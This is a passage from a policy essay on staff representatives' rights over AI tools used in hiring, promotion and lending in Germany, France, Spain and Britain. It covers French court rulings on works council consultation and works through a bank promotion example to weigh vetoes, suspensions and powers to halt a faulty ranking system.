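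A French representative can also formally alert the employer to a violation of people's rights, for instance if recruitment or bonus software discriminates. The employer must then investigate and end any violation.

| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Software that can monitor employees | agreement or a binding award | consultation |
| Criteria and tools for choosing applicants | consent to selection guidelines | information, or consultation if the tool is a new technology |
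| A particular hire or promotion | consent, which the council can refuse on listed grounds | no general right |
| If the council objects to a system | conciliation committee decides | employer decides |
| Cost of an expert on AI | employer pays | employer normally pays 80% |

### When a pilot is really a rollout

On 14 February 2025 a judge in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended several AI tools at the insurer MetLife. According to an online summary of the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company* (2025), MetLife began a consultation in September 2024 after repeated requests from the works council, but continued to introduce the tools before the council gave its opinion. The tools included Synthesia, which generates videos, and Finovox, which looks for forged documents, so the case had little to do with choosing staff.

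MetLife said the tools were only in a pilot phase. The judge found that all the employees concerned were already using them, at least in part, so the pilot was the first stage of the rollout. The judge ordered the suspension to last until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 for each breach, and awarded the council €5,000 in provisional damages. An employers' lawyer describes the ruling in the legal weekly Semaine sociale Lamy (2025).

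A Paris judge had made a similar distinction in January 2024. The employer in that case was testing a platform on which staff recorded the time they spent on each task, next to a standard time for it. The judge held that an employer need not consult the works council about a trial that helps it decide whether to introduce a system. This employer had already decided to introduce one, so it should have consulted the council first.

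In February 2026, however, another Paris judge found that a company did not have to consult its council about a four-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Employees had volunteered, and the company had not yet decided to keep the tool. According to *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the judge considered the council's fears about lost jobs and heavier workloads hypothetical, and added that higher productivity was not in itself a danger to health.

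It is reasonable to let an employer try a tool before consulting anyone about buying it, but a trial of promotion software can do lasting harm. If the company uses the scores in even one promotion round, anyone promoted because of a faulty score keeps the post after the trial ends. The company could learn much the same by running the software on last year's candidates, without affecting anyone's career.

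### New technology or a new version

Disputes also arise when an employer replaces one program with another. In September 2025 a Paris judge reached different conclusions about two tools at the broadcaster France Télévisions. MedIAGen gives staff secure access to generative AI and lets them build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since the second quarter of 2024, and the company planned to offer it to everyone. The other tool was a new version of a chatbot that answers questions about holidays, pay and other personnel matters.

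In the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), the judge suspended the rollout of MedIAGen until the company had consulted its works council. She held that AI is plainly a new technology, and that the council must be consulted if it is even capable of affecting employees. She allowed the chatbot, although it now ran on a large language model, because the council had given an opinion on the original version in 2022 and had not shown that the new one would affect employees differently.

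The case most relevant to promotion is the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026). The software company CS Group, with 2,241 employees, was replacing a program in which staff listed their skills and generated CVs with two new ones. It informed its works council but refused to consult it, arguing that the old program already used AI and that the new ones did much the same things.

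The judge largely accepted the comparison but ruled for the council. Only two business units had used the old program, while the new ones would cover everyone. Managers would also use the data for annual appraisals, assignments and training decisions, whereas the old program had played no part in individual appraisals. She ordered a consultation and suspended the rollout until the consultation was complete. CS Group would owe €500 a day for each order it ignored, for up to 90 days, with a maximum of €90,000 for both.

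This is a sensible way to decide when a council should have a say, because a harmless list of skills can become a ranking once managers use it in appraisals. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* objects that the judge applied a rule about new technology to technology that wasn't new. It finds the reasoning in some of these rulings legally debatable but accepts that the trend favours works councils.

An appeal ruling has since strengthened that trend. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal suspended AI tools at a specialist media company, according to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026). The company had given its journalists an AI editorial assistant and issued a policy on tools such as ChatGPT. The judges held that a technology can be new to a company even if it is common elsewhere and some employees have already tried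 it on their own.

The Hamburg manufacturer had also issued rules on ChatGPT, but its council could not stop their use. The French right to be consulted covers more tools than the German right and can apply even where there is no risk of surveillance, but it is weaker because the German right lets the council negotiate what the tools may do.

French representatives continue to bring such disputes. In September 2026 a judge suspended the press group Gisi's plan to cut eight jobs linked to AI, according to Boursorama's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* (2026). Later that month a union at the Paris transport operator RATP formally complained that management had failed to consult elected representatives about AI, ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reported.

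### Employers' objections

Employers mostly complain about delay. Covington, a law firm that advises companies, warns in *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) that works council rights in Germany "may significantly affect project timelines and deployment strategies". The conciliation committee must act without delay, but the Act sets no deadline for its award, so a German employer can't plan around a fixed date.

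France's two-month delay is about 3% of the life of a system that a company expects to use for five years. That seems a short delay for a second opinion on software that affects careers. The objection to the delay is stronger for a company that introduces 30 small tools a year, or whose supplier updates a product every few weeks. France Télévisions told the court that it couldn't return to the old version of its chatbot because the supplier no longer maintained it.

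Expert and committee fees add to the cost, and they burden small employers more than large ones. But failing to consult can cost more. France Télévisions had to halt the rollout of a platform that hundreds of people had been using for over a year. The lawyer writing in Semaine sociale Lamy thinks that discussing the company's AI strategy early might have reduced the risk of litigation in the Nanterre case of February 2025. CMS also sees an advantage in telling the council about a trial in advance, since an informed council is less likely to demand a consultation.

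### Whether consultation changes anything

The most direct evidence comes from the OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms that Aloisi and De Stefano cite. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes a simulated system whose adjustable settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the settings and agreed on a design.

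The participants estimated the benefits for jobs and productivity themselves, because nobody tested the design in a factory. They also had none of the existing supplier contracts or past spending that make real employers less flexible. The experiment does show that the two sides' interests can overlap, and Milanez calls for larger studies in more sectors and countries.

It is harder to establish how often employers give representatives a serious say. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement by TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, says most firms in the OECD survey reported consulting workers but mainly consulted managers. TUAC also points to evidence from Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. CFDT thinks French companies discuss these tools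 with representatives too rarely, despite the many legal rights available.

A company that ranks its staff with the same software in Germany and France could test whether the stronger German rights change promotions. It could compare how often panels in each country depart from the ranking, and how the people they promote perform two years later.

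## Giving staff representatives a power to override

A German works council can block a promotion that breaks the agreed rules, but it can't choose who gets the post instead. None of the laws described so far lets staff representatives replace an algorithm's decision about an employee with their own. Unions, politicians and academics have proposed stronger rights, and Spanish banks have agreed to a few. Nearly all of these proposals and agreements leave the power to change a decision with the employer or someone the employer appoints.

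### What European unions have asked for

The European Trade Union Confederation has come closest to proposing a power for staff representatives to override algorithms. In a resolution of 6 December 2022, it called for an EU directive under which a worker or her representative "must be able to redress a decision made by an algorithm" to correct possible bias (ETUC, 2022).

"Redress" could mean that the representative can correct the decision herself or make someone else correct it. The rest of the resolution suggests the second meaning. A human decision-maker would apply criteria agreed with the representatives, and would have protection when departing from the algorithm's result. Representatives could review the system regularly and "demand adjustments or restrictions", but ETUC did not specify who would decide if the employer refused. They would have more power over software that monitors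 workers, because an employer could use it only under a collective agreement.

In its January 2026 reply to the consultation on the Quality Jobs Act, ETUC (2026) asked for a right "for workers to challenge and overrule automated decisions". Taken literally, this would let every unsuccessful candidate for a promotion overrule the ranking in their own favour. The detailed demands are more modest. They would let workers request a human review of significant decisions and have a union represent them.

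### A French bill for a second decision

Savoldelli, Apourceau-Poly and colleagues (2022), senators in the Communist-led group, proposed a right of appeal for French workers in *Proposition de loi relative à la maîtrise de l’organisation algorithmique du travail*. If an employer used automated tools to make, or help make, a decision that harmed a worker, she could appeal and put her case in writing. A human would then make a new decision, with reasons, that "entirely replaces the first".

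That person could not rely on the result of an opaque system, which the bill defined as one whose rules the worker could not see in full. The definition applied whether the employer kept the rules secret or the technology made a full description impossible. This requirement is stricter than an ordinary review, in which a manager can look at the score again and confirm it. A company that ranked its staff with a complex machine-learning model would have to justify the second decision without the ranking.

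But the bill did not specify who the human being should be, so the employer could presumably have picked a manager. In their introduction, the senators promised to strengthen works councils, yet the article on appeals does not mention them.

The Senate's social affairs committee rejected the bill on 29 March 2023. Apourceau-Poly (2023) supported the bill but set out the majority's reasons in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires sociales*. The majority argued that the bill added no guarantees for workers because employers were already responsible for decisions they made with software. It also considered it too early to legislate while the EU was negotiating its directive on platform work.

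The first reason doesn't address the appeal, because an employer's legal responsibility doesn't entitle an employee to a new decision. The second now looks weak, because the directive covers only platforms and other French employees gained nothing from the wait. Apourceau-Poly also warned the committee that countries take a long time to put directives into national law.

### What Spanish banks agreed

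Spain's national collective agreement for bank employees already has a clause on AI. CCOO's *XXV Convenio Colectivo de Banca 2024-2026* (2025), a union confederation's copy of the agreement, gives employees the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely and exclusively on automated variables", except where the law allows such decisions. An employee who disagrees with a fully automated decision can ask for help from people the company has designated. The clause gives borrowers no rights.

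Banks must tell staff representatives which data the algorithms use, how they work and how the bank evaluates the results. This duty applies only when personnel decisions rest on digital models with no human intervention, so a bank could try to avoid it by having a manager approve the software's list. Spanish law goes further. According to Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, employers in Spain must tell representatives about the inner workings of any algorithm that affects working conditions or access to a job.

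The clause keeps the GDPR's exceptions, and if banks treat it as a restatement of the GDPR, it has changed little in practice. It also isn't new, since CCOO (2021) listed a right regarding AI among the gains in the previous agreement.

That earlier agreement also created a joint committee that could serve as a model for a stronger power. The committee has up to six members from the employers and six from the unions (Boletín Oficial del Estado, Spain's official gazette, 2021). It interprets the agreement and can mediate or arbitrate in disputes the parties bring to it. It must decide within 15 working days, by a majority on each side. Banks and unions could give a similar body the job of reviewing disputed promotions, though they would need a way to settle deadlocks.

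At European level, bank employers and unions have agreed only on a principle. In their joint declaration, the European Banking Federation (2024) and the unions promised full respect for "human control", a phrase that leaves open whether a manager or a union has that control.

### British proposals and the Oxford options

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main union federation, wrote a complete draft law with lawyers and Cambridge researchers. They published it on 18 April 2024, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024). The draft, the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024), covers any decision that AI makes or supports, so an employer couldn't avoid it by adding a manager to the process.

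The bill includes a right to human reconsideration of high-risk decisions and, in a separate part, a duty to consult unions. That consultation would cover the risks to employees' rights and the employer's plans for dealing with them. The union's role therefore appears to be to influence the system, while someone else reconsiders the individual case. The bill had no government backing when the law firm Linklaters discussed it in *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?*

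*Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work* (Atkinson and Collins, 2024) proposes a trained technology representative in every British workplace. The local branch of a recognised union would appoint the representative, or workers would elect one if there was no recognised union. Employers would have to bargain before introducing a system that materially affected working conditions. Unions could audit the system if they thought the employer's information was wrong, and could bring legal claims for their members.

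A worker could ask a human to explain and review any management decision that an algorithm made or supported. This reviewer, not the technology representative, would have the authority to overturn the decision. Atkinson and Collins do not require the reviewer to be independent of the employer. A technology representative could at least help the worker prepare her case, and many workers need that help. In a TUC survey that Atkinson and Collins cite, only 21% of workers were confident that they or their union could effectively challenge an algorithm's decisions.

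The Oxford options, which Adams-Prassl published in June 2026, divide the powers in much the same way. An employee could contest a decision, have a human review it, and have the employer correct it if the facts or reasons behind it were wrong or unlawful. Representatives would receive information about the system, be consulted on its purchase and design, and be able to sue on behalf of groups of workers. Where national law already gives representatives a stronger right than consultation, that right would expressly cover algorithmic management. Adams-Prassl would ban automated dismissals, but not automated promotion decisions.

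### One promotion, three possible powers

Suppose a bank needs a new branch manager and 40 employees apply. Software ranks them partly by the value of the loans they sold over the past year, and a panel considers only the top ten. Daniel sold €1,080,000 in 12 months. Marta sold €800,000 in eight months and spent the other four on parental leave. She sold more per month worked (€100,000 against his €90,000), but the software compares yearly totals and ranks her 14th. The panel promotes Daniel, and Marta goes to her staff representatives.

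With a veto over each decision, the representatives could cancel Daniel's promotion even if the bank had broken no rule. This wouldn't give Marta the post, because the bank could run the selection again or leave the job vacant. A stronger power would let the representatives appoint her, but they have heard only one of 39 possible complaints. The candidate ranked 12th, for example, may also have taken leave and may have sold more than Marta.

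Representatives would hear mostly from people who were turned down, so they could easily cancel good decisions. Suppose the bank makes 50 promotions over two years and gets ten wrong. The representatives veto 12, of which five were wrong and seven were right. Even if every new selection after a wrong promotion succeeds, they have corrected five mistakes and undone seven good choices. By the test for overrides described earlier, the veto would do good only if more than half of their vetoes were justified.

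**Staff representatives could have the power to suspend a decision until someone reviews it.** They could hold up Daniel's promotion for, say, 15 working days. A reviewer from outside the panel would read all 40 files without seeing the ranking, hear from Marta and Daniel, and give written reasons. At 20 minutes a file, the reading would take about 13 hours. The reviewer might still prefer Daniel, perhaps because he has run a branch before, but would have to consider why Marta's yearly total was low.

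The value of this power depends on who reviews the decision. A manager chosen by the bank may be reluctant to embarrass the panel. A joint committee like the Spanish one would be more independent but could split evenly, so it would need a neutral chair or a rule that the original decision stands in a tie. The representatives should also have to give a specific reason for each suspension. Otherwise they could hold up every promotion to pressure the bank in a pay dispute.

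**A power to stop the system after a pattern of errors.** Over the same two years, the 50 selections attracted 2,000 applications and produced 500 top-ten places. Employees who had recently taken long leave made 120 of the applications and got 12 places, or 10%. The others got 488 places from 1,880 applications, or 26%. So large a gap would hardly ever arise by chance. It justifies stopping the ranking until the bank can explain it, though it does not prove that the software is at fault, because employees returning from leave might have had weaker records in other respects.

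The bank could fix the fault by comparing sales per month worked, which would help everyone who takes leave. While the software was off, panels would have to read every file. With 25 selections a year, that is about six hours of reading a week, which a large bank can manage. But stopping the software wouldn't help Marta unless the agreement also let the bank reopen past promotions. In a company that promotes two people a year, a pattern might take decades to emerge.

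The last two powers complement each other. Representatives can use a suspension to deal with an unusual case that no statistics would reveal, and the power to stop the software to deal with a fault that would otherwise produce the same complaint every month. A veto would mainly add influence over who is chosen, which representatives are least equipped to use well.

### Why representatives might do better than managers

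Reviewers who work for the employer have reasons to agree with its software. Polish job-centre clerks feared their supervisors, and several professionals in the European Commission's experiment said they would follow a policy that favoured some groups. Elected representatives owe their position to their colleagues, and German and French law gives them special protection against dismissal.

Staff representatives are not fully independent. A union may let a doubtful ranking system pass in return for a pay rise, and representatives have careers of their own in the company. Nobody seems to have tested whether they catch more errors than managers do. The field studies of hiring and lending suggest that they would do so mainly when they had information the software lacked. They have such information about Marta, because they know about her leave, but they may know nothing about how well Daniel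 runs a team.

Representatives can also compare cases. Marta can see at most her own result, and many employees can't see even theirs. In a Eurobarometer survey cited by ETUC, 6% of workers said their employer gave them access to the results of its automated analysis. A representative who hears from five people returning from leave can look for a common cause, much as the Houston teachers' union did with its members' scores.

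Under Adams-Prassl's options, representatives could sue over such a pattern but could not stop the software themselves. A court is better placed than they are to weigh the evidence fairly. But the Italian teacher whom the ministry wrongly sent to Puglia waited almost seven years for his judgment, and a bank that makes 25 promotions a year would make about 170 in that time.

Fear of reprisal also keeps people from complaining. Marta may not want to accuse the panel of unfairness when its members will decide on her next promotion. The Spanish union UGT wants a law to protect workers from retaliation when they exercise their right not to be subject to solely algorithmic decisions, its head of digitalisation writes in Social Europe (*For a law of ‘algorithmic justice at work’*). Such a ban is hard to enforce when the retaliation is a slightly worse appraisal. Representatives could raise the treatment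 of leave in general without naming Marta, but challenging Daniel's promotion on her behalf would reveal her identity.

### Objections and possible answers

Employers could reasonably object that representatives would have power without responsibility. If they vetoed Daniel and the branch lost customers because it had no manager, the bank would bear the loss. If Daniel then sued for discrimination, it would be unclear whether the bank or the representatives were responsible. UGT already complains that employers, software suppliers and insurers can each blame someone else, and a veto would add staff representatives to that list.

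This is a serious objection to letting representatives choose the winner. It is much weaker against a suspension, because the bank, or a joint committee it has agreed to, still makes the decision. Atkinson and Collins would also make software developers jointly liable for breaches of employment law that their systems cause. The bank would then pay alone for a fault in software it had bought only if the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

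Confidentiality is a practical problem. To judge whether Marta lost unfairly, the representatives need to compare her file with Daniel's, which may contain a critical appraisal or details of an illness. Adams-Prassl would let representatives see a person's data only with that person's consent. Marta would agree, but Daniel has good reason to refuse.

The law could impose a duty of secrecy, as the Spanish agreement does on its joint committee. German employers must already show works councils documents about candidates for hiring or promotion, so such access is workable. To use a power to stop the system, representatives could rely on figures without names. The employer would have to supply these figures, so someone independent should be able to check them.

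Representatives can also face a conflict between colleagues. Daniel may belong to the same union as Marta and have voted for the same representatives, who might favour a friend or the candidate with more supporters in the next election. Italy's teaching unions faced a similar conflict when they negotiated an order of transfers that favoured some members over others.

Representatives can avoid much of this by challenging how the bank made the decision and leaving the choice of candidate to others. Without claiming that Marta was the better manager, they could argue that the panel should have allowed for leave. A representative who was a candidate, or close to one, should take no part. Daniel should also be able to respond before anyone takes the post away from him.

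How much harm a delay does depends on the decision. If the promotion brings Daniel €400 more a month, a three-week suspension postpones about €280 of pay, which the bank could give him later. The branch can probably make do with a temporary manager for that long. A bank that had to fill a fraud-prevention post might have a better case for appointing someone at once, provisionally, until the review was over. But if reviews had no deadline, even a weak complaint could block a post for months.

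### Outside applicants and borrowers

The case for these powers depends heavily on employees being able to choose and replace their representatives. Outside applicants can't do either. Their interests may also conflict with those of the staff, who might prefer an internal candidate, or fewer new colleagues competing for promotion. If representatives could veto individual hires, outside applicants would still be subject to a decision-maker they can't influence.

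The TUC's bill expressly covers jobseekers, but a right they can exercise themselves suits them better than an override held by a union that doesn't represent them. Staff representatives could still help if, for example, recruiters noticed that the software was rejecting nearly everyone with a foreign degree and their representatives had the system stopped. This would help applicants only when staff had noticed the problem and cared about it, so applicants would also need a regulator or an equality body that could act for them.

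Borrowers are even further removed from staff representatives. Loan officers may earn bonuses for lending more, so an override on loans would let their representatives take risks with the bank's money. The unions' proposals don't ask for such an override. The TUC's bill even excludes services that an employer offers to both its staff and the public, so a bank employee refused an ordinary loan by her own bank's software would apparently have to complain as a customer.

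### Protecting the loan officer's judgment

In a bank, such a power would mainly protect the people who review the scores. Suppose loan officers get a lower appraisal if they depart from the software in more than 5% of cases. An officer with 200 borderline applications a month can then depart from it ten times without hurting her appraisal. If 30 applicants have a good explanation that the score doesn't reflect, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, she has to reject 20 of them or accept a worse appraisal.

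The loan officer's representatives could suspend the appraisal, or have the 5% limit stopped if it discouraged many officers from using their judgment. ETUC's 2022 resolution supports this kind of protection for decision-makers who don't follow the algorithm. Borrowers would benefit too, because an officer can hardly carry out a meaningful review if she loses a promotion for disagreeing with the algorithm.

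The protection shouldn't cover every override. At the Chinese lender described earlier, officers added less profit when the borrower came from their home town, and a bank needs to be able to deal with officers who favour people they know. The bank could protect officers who record a specific reason for each departure from the score, and still check later whether the loans were repaid. The 30 applicants would also need their own right to a review, since the officer's representatives have no duty to ask for one.
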